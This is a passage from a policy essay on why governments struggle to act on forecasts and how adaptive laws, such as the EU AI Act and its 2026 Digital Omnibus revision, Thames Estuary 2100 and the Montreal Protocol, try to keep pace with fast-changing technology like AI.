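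The percentages are less precise than they look, since the first and third obstacles differ by only three people. The researchers found interviewees mainly through earlier forecasting projects and academic contacts, so the sample probably leaves out analysts who had never heard of the market. They mainly asked how to make future projects permanent, not why this one had failed, and inferred the obstacles largely from the remedies interviewees suggested. One of the researchers, Michael Horowitz, directed Perry World House, a research centre that had campaigned for a new government forecasting platform. Ciocca and colleagues, who also worked there, report 25 interviews that appear to be the same ones, so their similar conclusions add little independent support.

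### Forecasts that nobody needed

A former member of the Good Judgment Project, whose forecasts had beaten this market, calls such explanations self-serving. The essay *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments to organisations* argues that forecasting platforms answer questions that decision-makers care less about. Because a tournament is a game, its players want questions with clear rules, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles before the end of October, but a minister wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do about it. These platforms also give little warning of dangers nobody has thought to ask about.

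The essay's author now works at the Swift Centre, which offers organisations an alternative in which forecasters explain their reasoning on one large topic. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, by the centre's director, similarly argues that forecasters spend weeks on the wording of a question and too little time on whether it is the right one. Both writers stand to gain from this diagnosis, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which wants the government to resume crowd forecasting, agrees with much of it. FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence* acknowledges that the IARPA tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and settle over those more relevant to policy.

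Some of the interviews also fit this explanation. One interviewee whom Samotin and colleagues counted under "lack of interest" said that forecasting tools made analysis more accurate rather than more useful. Another said that most important decisions do not depend on whether a risk is 20 or 40 per cent. That depends on the decision. Redesigning the British retraining scheme was worthwhile above a 10 per cent chance of mass unemployment, so raising the forecast from 5 to 15 per cent would reverse the decision, but raising it from 20 to 40 per cent would not affect it. The people running a prediction market can only learn where that threshold lies by talking to whoever has to decide.

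The essay also objects to the cost, which is normally at least six figures. Cost matters less now that AI systems make short-range forecasts cheaply. But cheaper forecasts aren't necessarily more relevant, and an agency could now easily produce many more that go unread.

### What governments have tried since

The market's American successor was a public platform that changed operators twice. Georgetown University ran it as Foretell, and in 2022 it became INFER at the University of Maryland. It focused on science and technology, including AI. Deputy Director of National Intelligence Morgan Muir had announced a new forecasting effort at the National Intelligence Council, and Ciocca and colleagues expected two more platforms for government staff within the year.

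The research organisation RAND took over the crowd-forecasting programme INFER in 2024. In May 2025, RAND still aimed to make it the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025), but the programme has since closed. According to RAND, 3,433 people submitted 200,901 forecasts and wrote 183,752 explanations of their reasoning. The public archive includes the forecasters' accuracy rankings and 298 scored questions, but no list of decisions that the forecasts influenced.

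Britain launched its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* reported that the platform had 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries in its first year, and that about 200 of them took part regularly. They worked on 30 to 40 questions at a time, using only public information. Membership later reached 2,000. RAND announced that Cosmic Bazaar and INFER would forecast the same questions and compare the results.

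Ciocca and colleagues present Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the United States, mainly because so many people joined. But the American market had more than twice as many participants and still had almost no effect on reports. The British government has not published accuracy scores for Cosmic Bazaar or an example of a decision it changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had more effect.

More recent proposals start from the decision a forecast is meant to inform. FAS wants the officials who will use a forecast to help write the question, and wants a later review of whether the forecast affected what they did. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman) begins with scenarios, identifies the forces behind each one and the early signs of those forces, and writes forecasting questions only about the signs that would be most valuable to know. Forecasters' probabilities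 then feed back into the scenarios. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) would fit forecasting into the methods intelligence analysts already use, which might provoke less resistance than a rival system. None of these proposals has yet produced a documented change in policy.

### Voters and preparedness

Acting on a forecast is also hard for elected politicians because prevention costs money now and its success is hard to see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra measured how voters respond to disaster spending, using data on federal spending in American counties from 1985 to 2004 and the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They followed the same counties over time to separate the effect of spending from lasting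 political differences between counties.

Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but they detected no gain where it had spent more on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Over the period they studied, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $195 million on preparedness.

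Later work supports the finding on relief. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves reported in 2011 that American voters punished presidents who refused a governor's request for disaster aid. Germany's governing Social Democrats provided generous aid after the Elbe flooded in 2002. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller estimated that this raised the party's vote by about seven percentage points in flooded areas. About a quarter of that gain lasted until the next election, in 2005.

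The finding on preparedness is less certain. Preparedness budgets were so small that many voters could not have noticed them, so the data are weak evidence of how voters would respond to a large, well-publicised programme. The $15 figure is also an estimate from places that chose to prepare, which may have differed from other places in ways the analysis did not account for.

In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Sean Gailmard and John Patty challenged Healy and Malhotra's explanation that voters are short-sighted. In their mathematical model, voters are rational but cannot tell whether a politician who wants to build a flood wall has seen a real danger or wants to reward a contractor. After a flood, everyone can see that relief is needed. Voters may therefore have good reason to be more suspicious of spending on prevention than on relief, and politicians who know this will do too little prevention.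 If Gailmard and Patty are right, a trusted public forecast could help by showing voters that the danger is real. It would help much less if voters are short-sighted.

### When governments do pay early

Governments sometimes accept costs now for benefits that will arrive long after the next election. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), Alan Jacobs studied when they do this, using more than a century of pension decisions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. He concluded that three conditions must all be met at the same time.

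The first condition is electoral safety. Ministers must believe they can stay in office despite the immediate cost, perhaps because the opposition is weak or has agreed to share the blame. They must also expect the investment to work, which includes believing that a later government won't spend the savings on something else. The last condition is institutional capacity, meaning that ministers can pass the measure despite resistance from organised groups that want others to pay.

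A forecast contributes mainly to the second condition. It can persuade a finance minister that a pension fund will run out of money, but it does not give the government a parliamentary majority or end an industry's opposition, so even perfect forecasts would often go unused. Jacobs's evidence comes from a few cases in one policy area, and electoral safety is easier to recognise after a government has survived than before it takes the risk.

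### The pandemic that Britain rehearsed

Before 2020, many rich countries rated a pandemic as highly probable but did little to prepare for its effects, according to the OECD's *The Triple Challenge of Embedding Strategic Foresight in Government*. Britain is the best-documented example, because a public inquiry led by Heather Hallett, a retired judge, took evidence on the country's preparedness and published its findings in July 2024.

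In its 2017 risk register, the British government ranked an influenza pandemic among the gravest dangers to the country and estimated that it could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It expected a new infectious disease other than influenza to kill up to 100. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000. Officials had foreseen deaths on this scale, but from the wrong disease, and the Covid-19 inquiry found that they had planned almost entirely for influenza. In their 2011 strategy, they assumed that the virus would spread whatever the government did. They included no plan for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and had not considered lockdowns.

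Exercises had revealed some of the gaps in Britain's pandemic plans. In February 2016, officials worked through a simulated outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. They discussed protective equipment, contact tracing and whether to quarantine people who might have caught the disease. That October, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic over three days. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. They drew 22 lessons, and by June 2020 the government had fully dealt with only eight.

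One reason is that many of the same staff were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. The National Audit Office found that the Cabinet Office had assigned 56 of the 94 staff in its emergency planning unit to that work. Leaving without a deal had a set date and the prime minister asked about it, neither of which was true of a pandemic. The government also did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, so voters could not have rewarded or punished anyone before then for the response to it.

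The United States ran a similar exercise even closer to the pandemic. From January to August 2019, the federal health department held Crimson Contagion, a simulation in which an influenza virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. A draft report that October described confusion about which agency was in charge and shortages of medical supplies. COVID-19 arrived three months later, which left little time to fix these problems.

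Ministers also remembered being criticised for doing too much. In 2009 the French health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of swine flu vaccine. The disease turned out to be mild, fewer than six million people took the vaccine, and Bachelot faced years of ridicule for the expense. By early 2020 France had let its stock of surgical masks fall to 117 million, far below its earlier target of one billion.

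Short terms in office give ministers less reason to prepare for rare disasters. If a severe pandemic has a 3 per cent chance of starting in any year, a health minister who serves for two years has a 94 per cent chance of not facing one in office. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one is about 60 per cent, so preparing makes sense for the country, even though nearly every minister who pays for it will leave office before it is needed.

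### Canada's pension forecast

A Canadian forecast from the same era as the early pandemic plans had a very different reception. In February 1995 the chief actuary, who was legally required to report on the Canada Pension Plan, projected that the plan's reserve fund would run out by 2015. Without reform, worker and employer contributions would have to rise from less than 6 per cent of covered earnings to 14.2 per cent by 2030.

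The federal and provincial governments published the figures, consulted the public and reached an agreement in February 1997. They raised contributions to 9.9 per cent by 2003, trimmed some benefits and set up an independent board to invest the money. Actuaries later found that 9.9 per cent was enough to sustain the original benefits, and by 2025 the fund held more than C$700 billion. Workers paid much more within six years in return for benefits spread over several decades. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that politicians should avoid this kind of bargain.

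All of Jacobs's conditions held. The governing Liberals faced an opposition split between two conservative parties, and provincial governments of several parties signed the agreement, so no rival could easily exploit the cost. Ministers trusted the projection because most of the future pensioners were already alive and working. The new investment board made it harder for later governments to spend the savings. The agreement was difficult to reach and to undo because changes to the plan needed the consent of two-thirds of the provinces with two-thirds of the population.

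The pension forecast also suited the decision better than the pandemic warnings did. Ministers had to set a contribution rate, and the actuary's report gave the rate they would need if they waited. Cygnus produced 22 lessons for many bodies, with no estimate of the consequences of ignoring them. But pandemic planners could not simply have copied the actuary, because ageing is steady and nearly certain, while a pandemic may come next year or not for fifty years, and a minister can always hope that it will come later. In this respect, most risks from a new technology are more like a pandemic than like ageing.

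### A commissioner for future generations

One proposed remedy is to give an official the job of speaking for people who will live with today's decisions. Wales has done this for longer than almost anywhere else. Under the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, ministers and public bodies must consider long-term needs and try to prevent problems. A commissioner, in post since 2016, advises them and can review how they make decisions, but cannot stop a project. Ministers and public bodies must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations and give their reasons if they reject any.

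Supporters' favourite example is the decision by Mark Drakeford, the first minister, to reject a new stretch of the M4 motorway around Newport in June 2019. The road would have cost about £1.6 billion, and the inspector who held the public inquiry had recommended building it. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had argued that the road would fail future generations. Drakeford cited the cost and the damage to protected wetlands, and said he would have refused even if the money had been available. Howe's opposition made the refusal easier to defend, but nobody can show that Drakeford would have approved the road without it.

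Broader evidence of the Act's effect is modest. Wales's auditor general reviewed ten years of work under the Act in 2025 and found that it had influenced how public bodies plan and make some decisions, but had not brought about the intended change across the whole system. When parents used the Act to challenge a school's closure, a High Court judge held that its duties were too general and aspirational for a court to enforce. Wales had also had a commissioner for four years before the pandemic, yet Hallett's inquiry criticised Welsh preparations along with those of the rest of the United Kingdom.

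In Jacobs's terms, a commissioner can make long-term benefits more believable and give a politician some political protection, but adds little capacity to overcome organised opposition. A stronger office might achieve more but not survive as long. Israel's parliament created a commissioner in 2001 who could demand information and ask for time to examine bills. Members came to resent the interference, and parliament did not fill the post again after the first term ended in 2006.

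A narrower remedy is to require people to respond publicly to forecasts. Fifteen of the 25 officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed thought that analysts should have to mention a relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. Hallett recommended a similar duty for pandemic planning, with a national exercise at least every three years, a published report within three months and a plan of action within six. This would let voters and journalists see which lessons the government had not acted on, which they could not do after Cygnus. Britain ran a large new pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. The first useful measure of its effect will be how many of its lessons the government has implemented by the next exercise.

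## Laws that can be revised as the technology changes

A government that cannot foresee a technology's effects, or cannot get anyone to act on a forecast, can choose a policy that would work acceptably in many possible futures and revise it as evidence comes in. This approach, called adaptive policy, is the main alternative to better prediction. It has worked well for slow, measurable dangers such as ozone loss. AI is a harder case because it may change greatly while a legislature debates a single amendment.

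### Keeping decisions easy to reverse

Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to control when least is known about its effects, and he did not expect better forecasts to solve this problem. He advised governments to assume that some of their decisions will be wrong, and to favour decisions whose errors they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. For example, a government that orders twenty small power stations over ten years can stop after the third if demand is lower than expected, whereas a government that orders two very large ones has to finish them or write off the money.

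Keeping a decision reversible has a cost, as Croy objected. Suppose a health service can rent an AI diagnostic system year by year, or save £60 million by signing a ten-year contract that would cost £400 million to leave. Renting is worth the extra £60 million only if the chance of wanting to leave the contract is above 15 per cent. The service still has to estimate that chance, but this is easier than predicting specific problems because it doesn't have to know what will go wrong.

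A related method is to choose a policy that does acceptably in every plausible future, rather than the one that does best in the most likely future. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes applied it to long-range policy in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). One version compares policies by their regret, which is how much more a policy costs in a given future than the best policy for that future. The invented costs below are in billions of pounds, with regrets in brackets. The staged law starts with light rules and tightens them if AI reaches a stated level of ability.

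| Law | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 (0) | 4 (1) | 20 (14) | 14 |
| Strict | 6 (6) | 5 (2) | 6 (0) | 6 |
| Staged | 2 (2) | 3 (0) | 9 (3) | 3 |

The staged law has the smallest worst-case regret, and analysts can work this out without assigning probabilities. But if they leave out fast progress as too far-fetched, the light law does best, with a worst-case regret of 1. Deciding which futures to include is still a rough judgement of how likely they are.

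### Reviews, expiry dates and delegated powers

The mildest way to make a law adaptive is a review clause, which requires officials to report by a certain date on how the law is working, though legislators can ignore the report. A sunset clause is stronger because the law expires unless legislators renew it.

Expiry dates do not guarantee a serious review. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire in December 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A law can also expire before there is enough evidence to judge it. The American ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 after ten years. Christopher Koper, who evaluated it for the Justice Department, thought it was still too early to judge its effects definitively, because the law had exempted large-capacity magazines that people already owned and millions remained in circulation.

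Legislators can also delegate the power to update details. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the best example of this working. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the late 1990s. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, and governments can then tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a decision that binds every member without new ratification. The original target was too weak, so in 1990 governments replaced it with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that forward to 1996.

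### The Thames Estuary plan

Some policies set out in advance a sequence of measures and the points at which to switch from one to the next. Britain's Environment Agency did this in Thames Estuary 2100, its 2012 plan for protecting London from tidal floods. The agency expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres this century, but it considered rises of up to 2.7 metres instead of building for a single figure. Its engineers worked out how much rise each measure, from higher river walls to a new barrier, could cope with and how long it would take to build.

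The latest safe date for a decision then follows from a simple sum:

years left to decide = (rise the defence can withstand − rise so far) ÷ yearly rise − years needed to build

For example, suppose a sea defence can withstand a rise of 90 centimetres, the sea has already risen 30, and a replacement takes 25 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, it will reach the defence's limit in 60 years, so the agency has 35 years to decide. At 2 centimetres a year, it will reach the limit in 30 years, and the agency has only 5. Officials need to notice promptly when the rate changes, but they don't need to know the sea level in 2100.

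The agency therefore monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and building on the flood plain, and fully reviews the plan every ten years. After the first full review, it brought forward the deadline for raising river defences in central London from 2065 to 2050, and the decision on how to replace or upgrade the Thames Barrier from 2050 to 2040. With higher walls upstream, the existing barrier can close less often, which leaves more time to maintain it.

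The agency has revised the plan's dates, but the plan has not yet faced the harder test of getting a government to pay for a new barrier. Conditions have also been unusually favourable. Tide gauges have measured the Thames for generations, the sea rises slowly compared with the time it takes to build a wall, and the water does not react to the plan.

### What the EU AI Act missed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depended mainly on what a system was for. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, place strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applicants, and require companies to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot. A general-purpose model, which can draft a letter, write software or assess a job application, fitted none of these categories until someone built a particular product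 with it.

OpenAI had released such a model, GPT-3, in 2020, so the Commission had underrated an existing technology rather than failed to foresee a new one. EU governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, but the negotiating position they adopted six days later left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk duties should apply to general-purpose systems. Parliament proposed direct duties for the makers of these models in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made their importance obvious, and negotiators agreed on the final version that December. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

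Every maker of a general-purpose model must now keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Makers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

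A legal threshold set at a fixed number of operations goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. Over three years that is 4.5 halvings, or a 23-fold reduction. At that rate, a developer could match a 2023 model that took 10^25 operations with about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the threshold. Xavier (2026) concludes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete, because much recent progress has come from refining models after their main training and letting them compute for longer before they answer.

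The legislators anticipated some of this and divided the power to update the Act:

| What changes | Who decides | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a particular model poses systemic risk | Commission | An individual decision |
| The 10^25 threshold, and added benchmarks | Commission | A delegated act, which Parliament or the governments can block within three months, or six if they extend the period |
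| High-risk uses within the eight areas already listed | Commission | A delegated act |
| New high-risk areas, new bans and starting dates | Parliament and the governments | A new law |

The Commission can therefore correct a poorly chosen number fairly quickly, but if AI caused serious harm in an area nobody had listed, addressing it would require a new law.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Act's first major revision changed its starting dates, which the Commission had no power to move alone. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun six days later. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August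 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Those dates are more than six and a half years and more than seven years, respectively, after the Act was first proposed.

Other duties were already in effect, and the revision added new ones. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that during the negotiations Parliament added a ban, which the Commission had not proposed, on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. This is a point in favour of revision, since legislators could respond to a harm without writing a separate law.

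The gap over general-purpose models was a failure of prediction, but the delay to the high-risk duties was a missed second-order effect, because it came from how institutions responded to the Act. Legislators wrote those duties in broad terms, partly to keep them from going out of date, and left the technical details to Europe's standards bodies. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that follows a published standard will be presumed to comply. But the standards bodies, where experts from companies and national delegations work by consensus, missed their original deadline of April 2025, and some governments were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new law gives both delays as reasons for the postponement.

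The Act was worded broadly to keep it adaptable, but this made it depend on documents that did not exist. That problem would have been much easier to foresee in 2021 than ChatGPT. A group drawing a futures wheel could have written "companies need standards" in the first ring, then asked who would write them, how long similar standards had taken and what companies would demand if the standards were late.

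The postponement also has a second-order effect. According to The Legal 500, high-risk systems on the market before the new dates generally come under the Act only if their makers later change the design significantly. A company that expects strict duties in December 2027 therefore has a reason to start selling its product in November and then leave the design alone, even if a redesign would make it safer.

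The Commission had proposed a more adaptive timetable, in which the duties would begin a set period after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. A conditional date better fits the real obstacle, which is whether the standards and support are ready, but some of the companies helping to write the standards would have gained time by writing them slowly. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the whole revision is mostly cosmetic, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only given itself more time.

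### What European experts expected

While the original Act was being finished, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked specialists what would keep it from becoming obsolete (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey designed to bring out disagreements about policy rather than produce a consensus forecast. Of the 203 people they invited in spring 2024, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds.

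In the first round, 81 per cent of the panel thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. About a third thought the Act's risk categories would be future-proof, a quarter did not, and the rest were neutral.

In the second round, the experts rated what mattered most for keeping the Act flexible. These are some of the results:

| Factor | Total score | Share calling it important |
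|---|---|---|
| Enough resources for enforcement | 80 | 84% |
| Updates by the Commission | 71 | 78% |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI | 65 | 61% |
| Writing standards with industry | 64 | 55% |
| Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision | 61 | 50% |

Drafters of European laws have relied heavily on neutral definitions and sandboxes. This ranking challenges that approach, suggesting that a law stays current because competent people with enough money keep applying and amending it, rather than because it was cleverly worded. Several respondents cited the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which they thought the Commission had enforced weakly and hardly amended.

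The survey records opinions and does not test which laws have lasted. Only two people from industry answered the first round and only one answered the second, which may help explain why 80 per cent rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues also warned that the Omnibus might remove enforcement tools. The Legal 500 describes the final version as strengthening them, so it seems the warning was either too pessimistic or heeded.

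### Can revision keep pace?

One measure of how fast AI changes is the growth in time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

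If the doubling time stays constant, growth over any period is:

growth = 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a two-year legislative process spans 6.7 doublings (24 ÷ 3.6), or about a hundredfold increase. The table compares this with other procedures and with the seven-month doubling time METR had estimated for 2019 to 2025.

| Procedure | Months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if it takes 7 months |
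|---|---|---|---|
| A delegated act, assuming six months in all | 6 | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| The Digital Omnibus | 8 | 5-fold | 2-fold |
| A two-year legislative process | 24 | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| The AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 | 2,000-fold | 50-fold |

At the faster rate, a bill introduced when AI can do 27-hour tasks would become law when AI can do 2,700-hour tasks, equivalent to about sixteen months of full-time work. A hundredfold increase in task length does not make AI a hundred times as useful or dangerous, and this projection also depends on several assumptions.

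The arithmetic depends on a reliable doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A 10 per cent change in the doubling time in either direction would put two years' growth between about 70-fold and 170-fold. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

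The doubling time also has to stay constant. It could lengthen if companies run short of money, chips or electricity, or shorten if AI speeds up research on AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a best estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Simply halving the 3.6 months would also be wrong, because that figure may already include some of the acceleration.

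The most serious doubt is whether tasks with checkable answers represent ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares projections from such benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, he puts the real-world horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The projections are 41 and 33 times longer. That gap alone would not help legislators much, because if both measures doubled every 3.6 months, real work would reach any given level only about 19 months after the benchmark. Naam's more important claim is that the real-world horizon is growing far more slowly than the benchmark horizon.

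OpenAI's own figures are consistent with both views. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October 2026 the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The task length at which they succeed 23 per cent of the time therefore at least doubled in seven months, while METR's trend would imply almost a fourfold rise.

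How quickly a law goes out of date also depends on its subject. A right to appeal against an automated credit refusal makes sense however capable the system is, but a rule requiring a person to check every line of code an AI writes could become impractical within months. Legislators can leave the first kind of rule alone for years and reserve the fastest updating procedures for the second. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, so legislators should assume they'll need those procedures sooner than they expect.

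### The case for resilience

A society can also prepare for AI without predicting what AI will do, by making itself harder to damage. RAND (2026) proposes making resilience the central goal of AI policy, and defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. For example, a hospital that can work on paper for three days is safer whether an AI agent, an ordinary criminal or a flood disables its computers.

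Conventional risk assessment requires estimates of how likely and how severe a harm is. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), published on OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy, argues that nobody can estimate these well for many AI risks, because there is little history, the systems keep changing, and their behaviour in tests does not always show how they will behave in use. Officials may know that AI can help with certain cyberattacks without knowing how many more attacks there will be. The article discusses a guide that three researchers wrote with the support of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The guide recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and preserving the ability to adapt.

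Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that governments can rely on making every model safe or keeping it from people who would misuse it. But they also think that how fast AI affects society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. If so, institutions have some time to reform even while benchmark scores rise quickly. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

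Their argument weakens the conclusion that a hundredfold rise in time horizons must overwhelm a two-year legislative process. It is most convincing for AI's effects on work or medicine, which depend on employers, professions and regulators. It is less convincing for cyberattacks and other misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for a hospital or a government to reorganise.

Governments that invest in resilience still have to choose among measures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* catalogues more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks, and no government can pay for them all. A finance ministry choosing between hospital backup systems and vaccine factories has to estimate, at least roughly, which disaster is more likely and how much each measure would help. Without such estimates, a government will probably spend its money preparing for a repeat of the most recent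 disaster.

### Choosing a trigger

Xavier proposes "if-then" triggers for public bodies. If AI reaches a stated ability, or a certain kind of incident occurs, stricter controls begin automatically, and officials review the arrangement every three or six months. He has not tested the proposal. Automatic controls would save the time a legislature spends debating, but only if someone chooses the right trigger beforehand, which requires forecasting.

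In *How I Approach AI Policy*, the American policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) describes applying such a test to his own opinions. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI, but said he would change his mind if models learned to reflect on their reasoning and correct their mistakes. In September 2024, OpenAI released a model that could do this, and a year later Ball supported a successor bill, SB 53. Publishing the condition in advance made it harder for him to change it later. The condition still rested on a prediction that this ability in particular would make catastrophic misuse more likely.

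Ball also thinks the computing threshold in SB 1047 was outdated before the governor vetoed the bill that same month, because the new model gained much of its ability from computing for longer when answering. The bill would have let a state agency change the threshold, but only from 2027.

A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. With a constant doubling time, the right level is:

trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(months needed to act ÷ doubling time)

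Suppose that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 1,000 hours, and that safeguards take a year to put in place. If horizons double every seven months, the trigger for starting work on safeguards should be about 300 hours, and if they double every 3.6 months, it should be about 100. A legislator who assumes the slower rate when the faster one is true will get a little over six months' warning instead of twelve. The planners on the Thames face the same difficulty, but they have decades to notice that they chose the wrong rate.

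### Harms that no review can undo

Adaptive policy relies on policymakers learning from mistakes, so it is a poor defence against mistakes that are permanent. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded. Similarly, revising a law after an engineered disease has spread cannot undo the harm to people who have already caught it.

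In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay an irreversible step, even when its expected benefits exceed its costs. For instance, releasing a model's weights now might bring benefits of £10 billion, with a 20 per cent chance of permanent damage worth £40 billion. The expected gain is 10 − (0.2 × 40) = £2 billion. But suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefits to £7 billion and reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer would then release the weights only if the model were safe, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 7 = £5.6 billion.

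The advantage disappears if nobody learns anything during the year, so a pause needs a research plan. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example if patients die while regulators study a medical system that could have saved them. A government weighing these losses again relies on estimates of how likely each one is.

### Lobbying and investment

Making a law revisable also gives companies a reason to lobby for changes. Those with a lot at stake can do so at every review, while most voters will not notice the review is happening. Revisions can also go beyond their original purpose. In the Omnibus, legislators reopened the AI Act mainly to deal with late standards, but they also removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of its high-risk rules, Mondaq reports. There may be good reasons for this, since machinery has its own safety law, but other industries will have noticed that reopening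 a law can lead to an exemption.

Uncertainty about future rules also deters investment. Companies that prepared for the August 2026 deadline spent money earlier than they needed to, and may wait longer next time. The Legal 500 advises businesses not to expect another extension, but legislators who have postponed one deadline will find it harder to convince companies that they won't postpone another.

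Solar subsidies in Spain and Germany show that how a law changes matters more than whether it changes. In 2007 Spain promised solar investors generous prices for 25 years. So many people built plants that the cost became unsustainable, and from 2010 the government cut payments even to plants that were already running. Investors filed dozens of international arbitration claims. Germany also had a boom, but it guaranteed each plant its price for 20 years and used a published formula to lower the price for new plants when installations ran ahead of target. Investors there could not know the next year's price, but they knew how it would be set and that it would not apply to plants they had already built.

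An AI law can copy only part of the German design. Legislators can state in advance what evidence would lead them to raise or lower a threshold, and give companies a fixed period to adjust. Exempting existing systems from all later changes would be a mistake, because a model already in use may turn out to be dangerous.
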